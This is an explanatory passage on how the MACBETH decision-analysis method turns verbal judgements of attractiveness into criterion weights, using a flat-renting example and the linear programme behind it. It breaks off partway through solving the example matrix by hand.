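# How the MACBETH method derives criterion weights from verbal judgements

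## What a criterion weight means in an additive model

MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique) is a method for comparing options that differ in several respects. It belongs to multicriteria decision analysis, in which people score each option on separate criteria and combine the scores using a weight for each criterion. Most such methods derive the weights from numbers given by the decision maker. In MACBETH, the decision maker instead describes the difference between two imagined options in words such as "weak" or "strong", and a linear programme (an optimisation problem in which the objective and every condition are linear) turns a set of these judgements into weights.

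Interpreting a criterion's weight as its importance, as people often do, is a mistake that can change which option wins. For example, a tenant looking for a flat might care about four criteria and set two reference levels of performance on each: a neutral level, which is neither attractive nor unattractive, and a good level, which is plainly satisfying.

| Criterion | Neutral level | Good level |
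|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | 1,200 euros | 900 euros |
| Commute | 45 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Floor area | 50 square metres | 70 square metres |
| Noise | street audible | quiet |

Flats can fall outside the range between these two levels. One at 850 euros is better than good on rent, and one at 1,300 euros is worse than neutral.

### The additive value model

An additive value model scores an option *a* by the formula

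V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a),

or V(a) = Σ wⱼvⱼ(a) for short. Here vⱼ(a) is the value of the option on criterion *j* alone, with 0 at the neutral level and 100 at the good level, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights sum to 1, so a flat at the good level on everything has an overall value of 100 and a flat at the neutral level on everything has 0.

Real flats mostly fall between the reference levels. Assume for simplicity that value is linear in rent, commute and floor area, and take some weights out of the air for the moment: 0.4 for rent, 0.3 for commute, 0.2 for floor area and 0.1 for noise. Flat A costs 975 euros, lies 45 minutes from work, has 60 square metres and is quiet, which gives it values of 75, 0, 50 and 100. Flat B costs 1,125 euros, lies 20 minutes away, has 65 square metres and looks onto an audible street, which gives it 25, 100, 75 and 0. Then

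V(A) = 0.4 × 75 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 50

V(B) = 0.4 × 25 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.1 × 0 = 55

and Flat B wins, narrowly, because its short commute more than makes up for its rent and its noise. In a model of this kind a strength on one criterion can always pay for a weakness on another. (A tenant who would not live on a noisy street at any price should strike the noisy flats off the list before adding anything up.)

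The formula also determines what the weights mean. The neutral profile is an imagined flat at the neutral level on every criterion, with an overall value of 0. Lowering only its rent, to the good level of 900 euros, gives the swing profile for rent, which has an overall value of 0.4 × 100 = 40. The swing profile for any criterion *j* likewise has an overall value of 100wⱼ, so a weight is the share of the total gain, from neutral everywhere to good everywhere, that comes from improving that one criterion. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, notes that "weight of criterion j" is an informal name for what is formally called a scaling constant. Morton also compares weights to exchange rates, since a point of value on rent and a point of value on quiet are as hard to add directly as pounds and euros. MACBETH derives its weights from questions about the neutral and swing profiles.

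### Order and difference

The sum makes sense only if the values on each criterion carry more information than a ranking. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so any other numbers in the same order serve equally well. If the rent values were ordinal, 90 and 26 would represent the rents of Flat A and Flat B just as well as 75 and 25, since A is still the cheaper one. But with those numbers V(A) becomes 56 and V(B) becomes 55.4, which changes the winner even though the tenant's information and preferences are the same.

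On an interval scale, the sizes of differences are meaningful as well as the order. The only free choices are the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so v can be replaced only by αv + β, with α positive. Setting the neutral level at 0 and the good level at 100 fixes both. Ratios of values still have no meaning, and the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns against reading a bar twice as tall as twice the benefit. But differences can be compared as ratios, so if the step from 1,200 to 1,050 euros is worth 50 points and the step from 1,200 to 900 is worth 100, the smaller cut is worth half the larger.

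These differences measure the difference of attractiveness between two options, that is, how much more desirable one is than the other to the person judging. Much of the literature calls this strength of preference. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, borrow an example from an older textbook in which a young doctor rates five cities as places to work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15, Ann Arbor 0. The ratings reflect the doctor's order of preference, but one difference in ratings must also be at least as big as another exactly when the doctor judges the corresponding improvement to be at least as big. So the doctor must consider moving from Chicago to Los Angeles (25 points) a bigger improvement than moving from Los Angeles to Boston (20 points). Squaring all the ratings and dividing by 100 keeps the cities in the same order,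 so the new ratings are still a valid ordinal scale. But those two steps become 13.75 and 20, which reverses the doctor's comparison, so the new ratings are not a valid interval scale.

Some economists and decision theorists have never been comfortable with comparing the sizes of improvements, because no choice shows that one improvement exceeds another in the way that signing a lease shows that a tenant prefers Flat B to Flat A. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote in 1981 that, if asked such a question, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". One possible way round the objection is to measure every improvement by what the person would pay for it, since payments are choices, at least hypothetical ones. In the flat example, with the weights above, one minute less of commuting is worth 1.2 points of overall value and one euro less of rent is worth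 0.133, so the tenant should be willing to pay nine euros a month for each minute saved. One can test this by offering the tenant pairs of flats.

Smith, who had started out on the sceptics' side, proposed this escape, and Dyer replied that it depends on the same kind of comparison. For the payments to add up across criteria, the amount someone would pay for a shorter commute must not depend on how much rent they already pay, which is itself an assumption about how improvements compare. It also forces value to be linear in money, which an additive model does not require. A tenant might reasonably feel relief when the rent falls from 1,200 to 1,100 euros but find a fall from 1,000 to 900 merely pleasant, and the payment method cannot represent those preferences. Dyer adds, from experience, that people are willing to compare improvements even where no money is involved. This doesn't really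 answer Machina, because willingness to reply to a question is weak evidence that the question has a clear meaning. MACBETH still rests on such judgements, so someone who rejects the notion of a difference of attractiveness altogether has no reason to accept weights built on it.

### When the criteria may be added

An additive model also requires a certain kind of independence between the criteria. Two different independence conditions have similar names, and practitioners often check only one.

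Mutual preferential independence holds when the trade-offs a person would accept between some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. If the tenant would pay 90 euros more to shorten the commute by ten minutes when the flat is noisy, the tenant would also do so when it is quiet. With three or more criteria, and given some technical assumptions, this condition makes an additive formula possible, meaning that some set of value functions has a sum that puts all the options in the right order.

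Difference independence holds when the size of an improvement on one criterion doesn't depend on the other criteria, so that going from 50 to 70 square metres, for example, is as big an improvement in a cheap flat as in an expensive one. Morton gives an example of how this can fail. A buyer who gets a large house cheaply values the extra space because they have money left to throw parties in it, while a buyer who pays a high price for the same house can't afford parties and just has more floor to clean. An additive model would give the extra space the same number of points in both cases, which can't be right for both.

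Mutual preferential independence can hold when difference independence fails, as in a case that Smith and Dyer work through. Let the value of a life depend on its quality q (from 0.2 to 1), its length l in years and its yearly consumption c, according to the product q × √l × u(c), where u rises with consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these do not depend on the third, so mutual preferential independence holds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c), that orders all lives correctly. But better health counts for more in a longer life, so difference independence fails. Suppose an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway, in value, between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer, given the product, is 0.6, but the sum of logarithms requires 0.447, whose logarithm is halfway between those of 0.2 and 1. An analyst who takes the natural answers for each criterion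 and adds the resulting functions gets a weighted sum of q, √l and u(c), which can rank lives wrongly. For example, it would give a life extension of zero duration points for excellent quality.

To get 0.447 from the person's answers, the analyst would have to ask how many years of life the person would give up for each half of the improvement, and adjust the halves until the two amounts matched. Smith and Dyer know of one application that used this procedure, and they doubt that even its subjects thought about the trade-offs. Everyone else asks the simple question and so relies on difference independence, whether or not they mention it. Smith and Dyer cite several published applications in which analysts justified an additive model by mutual preferential independence alone.

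The omission would be serious for MACBETH, because its questions are about differences from the outset. When the tenant judges how much better a rent of 900 euros is than one of 1,200, the rest of the imagined flat is at the neutral level, with a 45-minute commute, 50 square metres and an audible street. The additive formula then applies the same 40 points to that cut in rent for a large, quiet flat close to work, which is justified only if difference independence holds.

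The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to treat "it depends" as a warning sign, because a person who cannot say how much quiet matters without first knowing the size of the flat may be reporting a real interaction between the two criteria. Smith and Dyer recommend asking directly whether trade-offs between two criteria depend on the other criteria, and whether the value of an improvement on one criterion does. Redefining the criteria often removes the interaction. In one of Morton's examples, a buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but having one makes the other nearly worthless, so a single criterion for places to exercise solves the problem. Where redefining the criteria fails, analysts can use models that multiply as well as add, but these require more complicated questions.

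### Why a weight is not importance

Once the criteria pass these checks, they need weights. The Government Analysis Function rejects as invalid what it calls "simple weighting", which here would mean asking the tenant how important rent is compared with noise. A companion document for British civil servants, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the standard example of a family buying a car. The family will rightly say that safety is very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight because the difference between the safest and the least safe hardly matters. Morton goes further and calls questions about importance alone meaningless. The question of whether money or lives matter more has no definite answer until someone specifies how much money and how many lives.

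Suppose the tenant in the flat example looks at the market again and changes the benchmark for a good rent to 1,050 euros, with everything else unchanged. Value is linear in rent, so a cut of 150 euros is worth half as much as a cut of 300. The value of the swing profile for rent, measured in the old units, therefore falls from 40 to 20, which halves rent's unnormalised weight. The other three swing profiles are still worth 30, 20 and 10. Dividing each value by the new total of 80 gives weights of 0.25 for rent, 0.375 for commute, 0.25 for floor area and 0.125 for noise. Commute now has the largest weight instead of rent, even though the tenant's preferences have not changed.

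The values on the rent criterion change too, since 100 now stands for 1,050 euros. Flat A, at 975 euros, has a rent value of 150, and Flat B, at 1,125 euros, has 50.

| Good level of rent and weights used | V(A) | V(B) | Rent worth one minute of commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 euros, original weights | 50 | 55 | 9 euros |
| 1,050 euros, recalculated weights | 62.5 | 68.75 | 9 euros |
| 1,050 euros, original weights kept | 80 | 65 | 4.5 euros |

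With the recalculated weights, every overall value is the old one divided by 0.8, so the ranking of any set of flats stays the same. So does the rate of exchange between rent and commuting, which is the part of the model that comes from the tenant's preferences. The bottom row shows the result if someone thinks of 0.4 as the importance of rent and therefore leaves it unchanged. Each euro of rent then counts for twice as much against the other criteria, a minute of commuting is worth only 4.50 euros, and Flat A wins.

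So a statement such as "rent has a weight of 40 per cent" is incomplete without a range, such as "for a change from 1,200 to 900 euros". People do not seem to consider the range by instinct. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports experiments in which weights from direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range of outcomes at all. The dependence on the range is also a reason to choose the reference levels with some care. Many analysts put 0 at the worst option on the list and 100 at the best, which is simple, but a single new, very cheap flat then stretches the range for rent and makes the old weights wrong. If the tenant instead fixes neutral and good levels without looking at the list, the weights can remain valid when the available flats change.

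### Where MACBETH came from

By 1990 analysts had several ways to build interval scales and weights, but each required judgements that people find difficult. In direct rating, people have to give numbers, answering questions such as "if 1,200 euros is 0 and 900 euros is 100, what is 1,000 euros?" In bisection, they instead name the rent that lies midway in value between 1,200 and 900 euros, which means holding three rents in mind and comparing one difference with another. Weighting methods posed the same difficulties. Swing weighting requires a number for each criterion's improvement, and trade-off elicitation requires people to find a level at which two options become equally good.

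In the early 1990s, Carlos Bana e Costa, in Lisbon, and Jean-Claude Vansnick, in Mons, looked for a method between these that would build a proper interval scale without requiring anyone to state a number, and with only two elements to compare in each question. In their method, a person judges the difference of attractiveness between two elements by choosing one of six semantic categories, from "very weak" to "extreme". Bana e Costa and Vansnick presented this in *MACBETH* (1994) as an interactive way to build a value function, and *A new approach (MACBETH) to the problem of constructing a cardinal value* (1995) discussed it in relation to criticisms of direct rating and bisection. The calculation finds the scores and the boundaries between the categories together from that person's answers, so nobody has to decide beforehand how many points "strong" is worth.

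At first the calculation took a chain of four linear programmes, which the developers wrote in GAMS, a general language for optimisation problems. Even the earliest applications used it both to score options within a criterion and to weight the criteria. The first dedicated software followed in 1994, with a simpler objective that a person could work out by hand in easy cases. It was awkward to use in a live discussion because the person had to enter every judgement before the program could run and could not hesitate between two neighbouring categories. If the answers contradicted each other, the program produced a compromise scale but did not reliably show where the contradiction lay.

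Further mathematical work, much of it with Jean-Marie De Corte, removed these limits and led to the program M-MACBETH, which tests judgements as they are entered, even when many are still missing. In 2003, a version of MACBETH for scoring and weighting also became part of HIVIEW3, a commercial decision-analysis package. *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, De Corte and Vansnick, 2004) surveys the theory.

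## The questions MACBETH asks about reference profiles

In a MACBETH weighting interview, the decision maker compares a few imagined options. The decision maker first sets a neutral and a good level on each criterion. The interviewer then combines these levels into a single neutral profile and a swing profile for each criterion, which gives five imagined flats in the flat example.

| Profile | Monthly rent | Commute | Floor area | Noise |
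|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,200 euros | 45 minutes | 50 square metres | street audible |
| Rent | **900 euros** | 45 minutes | 50 square metres | street audible |
| Commute | 1,200 euros | **20 minutes** | 50 square metres | street audible |
| Area | 1,200 euros | 45 minutes | **70 square metres** | street audible |
| Quiet | 1,200 euros | 45 minutes | 50 square metres | **quiet** |

Each swing profile differs from the neutral profile on one criterion, and any two swing profiles differ from each other on two. These flats don't have to exist, since the tenant only has to picture them well enough to say how much better one would be than another.

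### The order of the questions

The interview begins by ranking the criteria. In *Procurement Decision Support for the Portuguese MoD*, Bana e Costa and Simões Marques (2009) quote the question they asked a commission buying armoured vehicles for the Portuguese army and navy. The commission members imagined a proposal at the neutral level on all four main criteria. The interviewer asked them to suppose they could raise just one criterion to its good level, and to say "for which criterion would this swing be most attractive". The interviewer repeated the question for the remaining criteria until all were ranked. Costs came first, followed by technical requirements, offsets (business that the seller must bring to the buyer's country) and delivery schedule.

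Morton has a more playful version for house buyers. A fairy godmother offers to improve a poor house but doesn't know how many wishes she has to grant, so the buyer must tell her in what order to make the improvements.

Suppose the tenant ranks the improvements in the order rent, commute, floor area, quiet. The interviewer then asks the tenant to compare each swing profile with the neutral profile and choose a semantic category for the difference. For rent, the interviewer could ask: "Compare a flat of 50 square metres on an audible street, 45 minutes from work, at 1,200 euros with the same flat at 900 euros. Is the difference of attractiveness very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme?" The tenant answers "extreme" for rent, "very strong" for commute, and "weak" for both floor area and quiet. These answers form the last column of the judgement matrix.

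The remaining questions compare the swing profiles with each other, and they are harder. The tenant has to compare a cheap flat far from work with a more expensive one close to work, and judge how much better the cheap one is. *Valuing health states*, a web survey in Portuguese, asked this kind of question about whole descriptions of a person's health. Respondents saw two descriptions and stated "the difference in preference between the following health states" by choosing one of seven answers, from "null" to "extreme".

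Other applications follow a similar sequence. To choose a maintenance policy for dialysis machines, Carnero and Gómez (2016), in *A multicriteria decision making approach applied to improving maintenance policies*, had three decision makers fill in the last column before comparing the swings pair by pair. Pires, Fiéis de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable multicriteria decision model to evaluate the integrated sustainability impacts*, took eight experts through the ranking, the single swings and the pairs to assess the effects of replacing beef with pulses in Denmark and Portugal. This order makes sense because the ranking settles which profile in each pair is better, and the last column lets people practise on flats that differ in only one respect.

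Each cell of the tenant's complete matrix below gives the difference of attractiveness between the row profile and the less attractive column profile.

| | Rent | Commute | Area | Quiet | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rent** | no | weak | strong | strong | extreme |
| **Commute** | | no | moderate | moderate | very strong |
| **Area** | | | no | very weak | weak |
| **Quiet** | | | | no | weak |
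| **Neutral** | | | | | no |

"No" means no difference, and it would also appear off the diagonal if the tenant found two swing profiles equally attractive. The cells below the diagonal are empty because they would only repeat the same comparisons in reverse. The categories can't fall from left to right along a row, because each column represents a worse flat than the one before.

People often hesitate between categories, and the method lets them choose more than one, as long as the categories are consecutive. They can answer "weak or moderate" or "strong to extreme", but not "weak or strong" without "moderate". Groups can also choose a range of categories to record a disagreement among their members. Bana e Costa (2008) recalls in lecture slides that "weak", "strong" and "extreme" were originally the fundamental categories. The M-MACBETH program dropped that distinction and treats all six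 categories alike.

An answer that spans all six categories, from "very weak" to "extreme", means only that one profile is better than the other. Bana e Costa, Angulo-Meza and Oliveira (2013), in *O método MACBETH e aplicação no Brasil*, therefore treat a purely ordinal answer as hesitation among all six. Khaled and Janati Idrissi (2012), whose *A Semi-Structured Tailoring-Driven Approach for ERP Selection* presents a method for choosing business software, likewise accept "I do not know" and interpret it as a difference of unknown size in favour of the better option.

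### What each answer implies about the weights

Since the neutral profile is worth 0 and the swing profile for criterion *i* is worth 100wᵢ, the difference between them is simply 100wᵢ. The difference between two swing profiles is

100wᵢ − 100wⱼ = 100(wᵢ − wⱼ).

So the last column holds judgements about the weights themselves, while every other cell holds a judgement about the difference between two weights. When the tenant calls the difference between the rent flat and the commute flat "weak", this means that the rent and commute weights are close together, and both could still be large. They are the two largest weights, as "extreme" and "very strong" in the last column suggest.

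MACBETH uses the words only to order the differences. Every difference in a higher category must exceed every difference in a lower one, but no category has a fixed size in points. Combining the answers gives conditions that the tenant never stated. Let R, C, A and Q stand for the weights of rent, commute, area and quiet.

| Two answers | Condition on the weights | In terms of flats |
|---|---|---|
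| Commute–area moderate, rent–commute weak | C − A > R − C | Commute's lead over area exceeds rent's lead over commute |
| Commute–area moderate, area–neutral weak | C − A > A, so C > 2A | The shorter commute is worth more than twice the extra space |
| Commute–neutral very strong, rent–quiet strong | C > R − Q, so C + Q > R | A short commute and a quiet street together outweigh the lower rent |
| Quiet–neutral weak, area–quiet very weak | Q > A − Q, so A < 2Q | The extra space is worth less than twice the quiet |

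The illustrative weights in the first calculation, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, break all four conditions. They are in the right order, so a tenant asked only for a ranking might have accepted them, but their equal steps of 0.1 don't fit someone who finds one step weak and the next moderate.

The interviewer can also check the conditions against a comparison the tenant has never made, between a quiet flat near work at 1,200 euros and a noisy one far away at 900 euros. The conditions imply that the tenant would prefer the quiet flat. If the tenant would take the cheaper one, at least one answer needs to be reviewed, or the criteria do not add up in the way the model assumes.

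If the tenant hesitates between two categories, the conditions become weaker but remain valid. A difference that the tenant calls "very weak or weak" must be smaller than any moderate one, but it need not be smaller than one called simply "weak". If the tenant had given that answer for area against quiet, it would no longer follow that the extra space is worth less than twice the quiet, but the other three conditions would still hold. The linear programme collects all such conditions and picks one set of numbers that satisfies them.

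### Why a question about importance gives something else

How the tenant ranks the rent flat and the commute flat depends on the reference levels. If a good rent were 1,050 euros instead of 900, a tenant with the illustrative weights would rank the rent flat below the commute flat, and the cell comparing the two would have to change direction. Asking the tenant how much more important rent is than commuting would be much quicker, but that question includes no levels, so the tenant might give the same answer whichever rent counted as good.

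"How much more" is also ambiguous. Many people would take it as a question about a ratio, but each cell in the matrix concerns a difference. Suppose one pair of criteria has weights of 0.04 and 0.01, and another has weights of 0.40 and 0.30. The first pair has the larger ratio (4 against 1.33) but the smaller difference (0.03 against 0.10). Someone thinking in ratios would give the first pair the stronger word, and MACBETH would then treat its difference as the larger one. Bana e Costa and colleagues distinguish MACBETH from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, another well-known method based on comparing pairs, because the latter uses ratio judgements.

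The word "importance" can be harmless if it refers to a specific improvement. The Portuguese commission, for example, judged the relative importance of its four swings. In 2012, a group assessing climate measures at a side event of the Rio+20 conference judged how important a "good contribution" on each of three criteria would be if the other two stayed at the status quo. The organisers first explained why one can't assign weights directly without considering the scoring scales.

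Bana e Costa and colleagues concede that this rigour makes the questions more complicated, and that the facilitator in Rio found it difficult to explain what the participants were supposed to judge. This is a weakness because someone who doesn't understand the question will probably answer the easier one about importance. The matrix won't show the mistake, since opinions about importance can be just as consistent as judgements of profiles. A facilitator could test for it by changing a good level and seeing whether the person's answers change.

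### How many judgements the matrix needs

With n criteria there are n + 1 profiles, counting the neutral one. A full matrix has n judgements in the last column and n(n − 1)/2 between swing profiles, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. So four criteria require 10 judgements and ten require 55. The 14 criteria in the study of beef and pulses would require 105, which is a lot for eight experts in an online meeting.

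The tenant doesn't have to fill in the whole matrix. In theory, n answers are enough, one fewer than the number of profiles. The tenant could compare only adjacent profiles in the ranking, or compare one profile with each of the others, as in the last column. The two options give different amounts of information. In the flat example, the answers for adjacent profiles are "weak" for rent against commute, "moderate" for commute against area, "very weak" for area against quiet and "weak" for quiet against neutral. These answers still imply that the extra space is worth less than twice the quiet, but no longer that a short commute and quiet together outweigh the lower rent. The questions in the last column are easier, but even combined with the ranking, their answers imply none of the four conditions in the table above.

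Bana e Costa recommends asking for some additional judgements to check the answers against one another. Comparisons between neighbours cannot contradict each other, however carelessly the tenant answers, because each concerns a separate step on the scale, and one can always choose four positive numbers in whatever order the categories demand. A contradiction can only appear when the tenant also judges a longer difference, such as rent against area, which must equal the sum of the steps within it. Judging all the neighbouring pairs and filling in the last column takes 2n − 1 answers for n criteria, or 7 for four criteria and 19 for ten.

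At least one answer must involve the neutral profile, because it sets the zero of the scale. Suppose the tenant compared only the swing profiles, and that their overall values were 40, 30, 20 and 10. Adding 100 to each gives 140, 130, 120 and 110, with the same differences between them. The first set gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the second, divided by its total of 500, gives 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Comparisons among the swing profiles alone are therefore consistent with both sharply unequal weights and nearly equal ones.

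### Choosing the reference levels

Some applications use the worst and best available performances as the two levels, and the interview works the same way with them. Using neutral and good levels requires a further judgement, but the weights then remain valid when the list of options changes.

This mattered in the Portuguese tender because the law required the ministry to publish its criteria and weights before companies submitted their bids, when nobody could yet know the worst and best performance on offer. Bana e Costa and Simões Marques add that the neutral and good levels made the criteria easier to understand and allowed the commission to judge each bid on its own merits. A bid below neutral was negative, one between neutral and good was positive, and one at good or above was very positive. On a scale from worst to best, an excellent bid could score 0 if the others were even better.

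Morton gives another reason, which applies when the decision maker can choose several options together, such as a set of projects. The value of two projects should then equal the sum of their separate values, which requires doing nothing to score 0. A scale that puts the worst project at 0 meets this requirement only if that project is worth the same as doing nothing.

Ranges taken from the available options also make weights hard to compare between decisions. Sportoletti, Bombaci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision‐Making on First‐Line Treatment Alternatives in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, used MACBETH with worst and best levels to weight six criteria for treatments in two groups of patients. Efficacy, the share of patients whose disease had not progressed after 42 months, ranged from 81.0 to 90.0 per cent across the treatments in patients with one genetic form of the disease and from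 69.8 to 81.9 per cent in those with the other, more aggressive form. Clinicians gave efficacy an average weight of 21 per cent for the first group and 36 per cent for the second.

Efficacy's higher weight when the disease is aggressive partly reflects a wider range between the reference levels. The range was about a third wider in that group, 12.1 percentage points against 9.0, while the ranges on the other criteria were the same. If clinicians valued each percentage point equally in both groups, the wider range alone would raise the weight from 21 to about 26 per cent. Most of the increase would still reflect a change in preferences. The weights would have been directly comparable if both groups had used the same two reference levels.

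This assumes that people take account of the range, but the experiments on ratings of importance give reason to doubt that they do. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) adds that scales tied to the options being compared tend to exaggerate small differences, and recommends scales whose ends do not depend on those options. Neutral and good levels can provide such a scale, but they do not help a person who ignores them.

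Because the reference levels are fixed, options can score below 0 or above 100. On rent, the flat at 1,300 euros scores −33 and the flat at 850 euros scores 117. In Rio, the best climate measure scored 117 overall. The worst scored −34, which meant that the group considered it worse than the status quo. An option can score above 100 overall and still do badly on one criterion. In the study by Pires and colleagues, replacing all beef with pulses in Portugal scored 102.37 overall but −233.33 for public acceptance.

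The same option scored 346.67 on affordability. That criterion had a weight of 0.0968, so it contributed about 34 of the 102 points. But the experts had judged the weight by imagining a much smaller improvement, from neutral to good, which is worth 100 on the value scale. The rest of the contribution depends on extending the scale far beyond the good level. The additive model permits this, but any error in the weight then counts about three and a half times as much as it would for an option at the good level. If most of the real options lie far outside the two reference levels, it would be better to move the levels.

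Practitioners don't all mean the same thing by "neutral" either. In the Portuguese tender it meant neither attractive nor repulsive, in Rio it was the status quo, and Pires and colleagues describe it as minimally acceptable. For example, a tenant who finds a rent of 1,200 euros neither attractive nor repulsive might still accept 1,300. With 1,300 as the neutral level, the improvement in rent would be 400 euros instead of 300, and rent's weight in the first, illustrative set would rise from 40 to 47 per cent. Either weight is correct as long as the rent scores use the same neutral level as the weight.

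Khaled and Janati Idrissi avoid scores outside the range by choosing stricter levels. Their lower level is the minimum a buyer will accept, and they discard any software below it. Their upper level is the best value a system could have, so nothing can exceed 100. But a theoretical best may be hard to picture, and interview questions about it may be hard to answer.

Vague levels cause a more basic problem, since the person may imagine a different option in each question. If the good level of noise were just "nice and peaceful", the tenant might picture a courtyard in one comparison and a house in the woods in another. The answers would then refer to two different swing profiles, and no single weight could represent both. The Portuguese tender used more concrete levels. For example, reloading the heavy machine gun took two minutes at the good level and five at the neutral level. Even a small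 change of wording can matter. Carnero and Gómez describe the last column as a move from neutral to "the most attractive impact level", but they describe the swings being compared with each other as moves from neutral to good. Unless good is also the top level on each criterion, the two parts of the matrix refer to different profiles.

The labels "good" and "neutral" can be misleading. In *A Meta-Analytic Framework for Developing Protocols to Attend Child and Adolescent Victims*, Trevizan, Siqueira and colleagues (2022) used MACBETH to help Brazilian services decide how urgently to refer victims of sexual violence. They had to stress that no such case is good or neutral and that the terms only marked thresholds, with emergencies below neutral and urgent cases between neutral and good. Names such as "lower" and "upper" would make this explanation unnecessary.

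An implausible level also distorts the answers. If the good rent were 200 euros, the tenant would wonder what was wrong with the flat, and might imagine damp walls or a fraudulent landlord. The answer would then reflect these suspicions as well as the rent, even though the profile is supposed to hold everything else at neutral. Combinations can be implausible too, especially when one criterion bundles several characteristics that rarely go together. The Portuguese commission had many such criteria, and its definition of "good" allowed for this. It defined a good combat system as one with good performance on all four characteristics, or any other equally attractive combination.

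## How the linear programme turns the answers into weights

The tenant has described the differences between the five flats in words. The next step is to give each flat a score so that the gaps between the scores agree with those words. Bana e Costa (2008) requires equally attractive profiles to have equal scores, and a more attractive profile to have a higher score than a less attractive one. The second requirement underlies the conditions on the tenant's weights, which require a difference in a higher category to exceed every difference in a lower one.

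Numbering the categories from 1 to 6 can't replace the calculation, because the resulting scores conflict with the tenant's judgements and with each other. The last column of the matrix would give rent 6 points, commute 5, and area and quiet 2 each, or weights of about 40, 33, 13 and 13 per cent. Area and quiet would then have the same weight, although the tenant finds the larger flat more attractive than the quiet one. The scores would also be inconsistent. If the rent flat is 2 points above the commute flat ("weak") and the commute flat is 5 points above neutral ("very strong"), then the rent flat is 7 points above neutral, but "extreme" counts as 6.

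Giving each verbal category a fixed size fails because gaps on a scale add up in a way that words do not. Each category has to cover a range of sizes, and the width of that range depends on the person's other answers. MACBETH therefore treats the boundaries between categories as unknowns and calculates them together with the scores.

### The programme with thresholds

In their 2004 survey of the theory, Bana e Costa and colleagues represent the boundaries as thresholds. Let s₁ to s₆ be the lower boundaries of the six categories from "very weak" to "extreme", so that a "weak" difference lies between s₂ and s₃. Let v(x) be the score of profile x. The programme, called LP-MACBETH, minimises v(top), the score of the most attractive profile, subject to the following conditions.

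| Condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| v(lowest) = 0 | The least attractive profile |
| v(x) − v(y) = 0 | Every pair with "no difference" |
| v(x) − v(y) ≥ sₖ + ½ | Every pair in category k |
| v(x) − v(y) ≤ sₖ₊₁ − ½ | Every pair in category k, except "extreme" |
| s₁ = ½ | The lower boundary of "very weak" |
| sₖ ≥ sₖ₋₁ + 1 | The other five boundaries |

The top line sets the zero of the scale. In a weighting matrix, this agrees with the additive model because the least attractive profile is the neutral one, which is already worth 0. When someone scores options on a single criterion, the zero is arbitrary, and the analyst can move it later.

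The equality condition gives two profiles the same score if the person sees no difference between them. The next two conditions keep each score difference above the lower boundary of its category and below the upper one. "Extreme" has no upper boundary because it is the highest category.

The rules require one difference to be strictly greater than another, but a linear programme can only handle "greater than or equal to", so the analyst has to specify a margin. Half a point on each side of a threshold keeps any two differences in neighbouring categories at least one point apart. The last two lines set the lowest threshold at half a point and keep the thresholds in order, at least one point apart, even when the person has not used some of the categories.

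If the tenant hesitates between several neighbouring categories, the lowest sets the lower bound and the highest sets the upper bound. For an answer of "weak or moderate", for example, the difference in scores must lie between s₂ and s₄, and s₃, the threshold between the two categories, does not constrain it. If the answers contradict each other, the programme has no solution because no scores satisfy all the conditions.

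### The same programme without thresholds

Later publications leave the thresholds out. In the version that Bana e Costa and colleagues gave in their 2013 article on applications in Brazil, the programme again minimises the top score, with the lowest score at 0 and equal scores for equally attractive options. Two conditions replace all those that involved thresholds:

- v(x) − v(y) ≥ k for every pair in category k;
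- [v(x) − v(y)] − [v(w) − v(z)] ≥ k − k′ whenever x and y are in category k, w and z are in category k′, and k is higher than k′.

So a "strong" difference must be at least 4 points, and it must exceed every "moderate" difference by at least 1 point and every "weak" one by at least 2. If a hesitant answer spans several categories, the programme uses the number of the lowest category when that difference must reach a minimum or exceed another, and the number of the highest when another difference must exceed it. Ishizaka and Siraj (2018), in *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, print the same programme in English and credit it to a 2012 article by Bana e Costa, De Corte and Vansnick.

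The two versions have the same solutions. The lowest threshold is ½ and each later one is at least 1 above the one before, so sₖ is at least k − ½. A difference in category k must exceed sₖ by at least ½, so it is at least k. There are k − k′ thresholds between a difference in category k and one in a lower category k′, so the spacing and margins keep the two differences at least k − k′ points apart. Conversely, any scores that satisfy the shorter version leave enough room between the categories to insert the thresholds.

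The version without thresholds is easier to read and to solve by hand, but the number of conditions grows quickly because each pair of answers in different categories needs its own. The tenant's ten answers give 40 such conditions. With ten criteria, a full matrix of 55 answers spread evenly over the categories would give 1,260. In the version with thresholds, each answer needs at most two conditions, however many answers there are.

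### Solving the flat matrix by hand

R, C, A and Q now stand for the scores of the rent, commute, area and quiet flats, and the neutral flat scores 0. Five of the conditions are enough to find the solution.

1. Rent over commute is "weak", so R − C is at least 2.
2. Commute over neutral is "very strong" and rent over quiet is "strong", so C must be at least (R − Q) + 1. Rearranging gives Q ≥ (R − C) + 1. Since R − C is at least 2, Q is at least 3.
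3. Area over quiet is "very weak", so A is at least Q + 1, which is at least 4.
4. Commute over area is "moderate" and area over neutral is "weak", so C − A is at least A + 1. That makes C at least 2A + 1, which is at least 9.
5. R is at least C + 2, which is at least 11.

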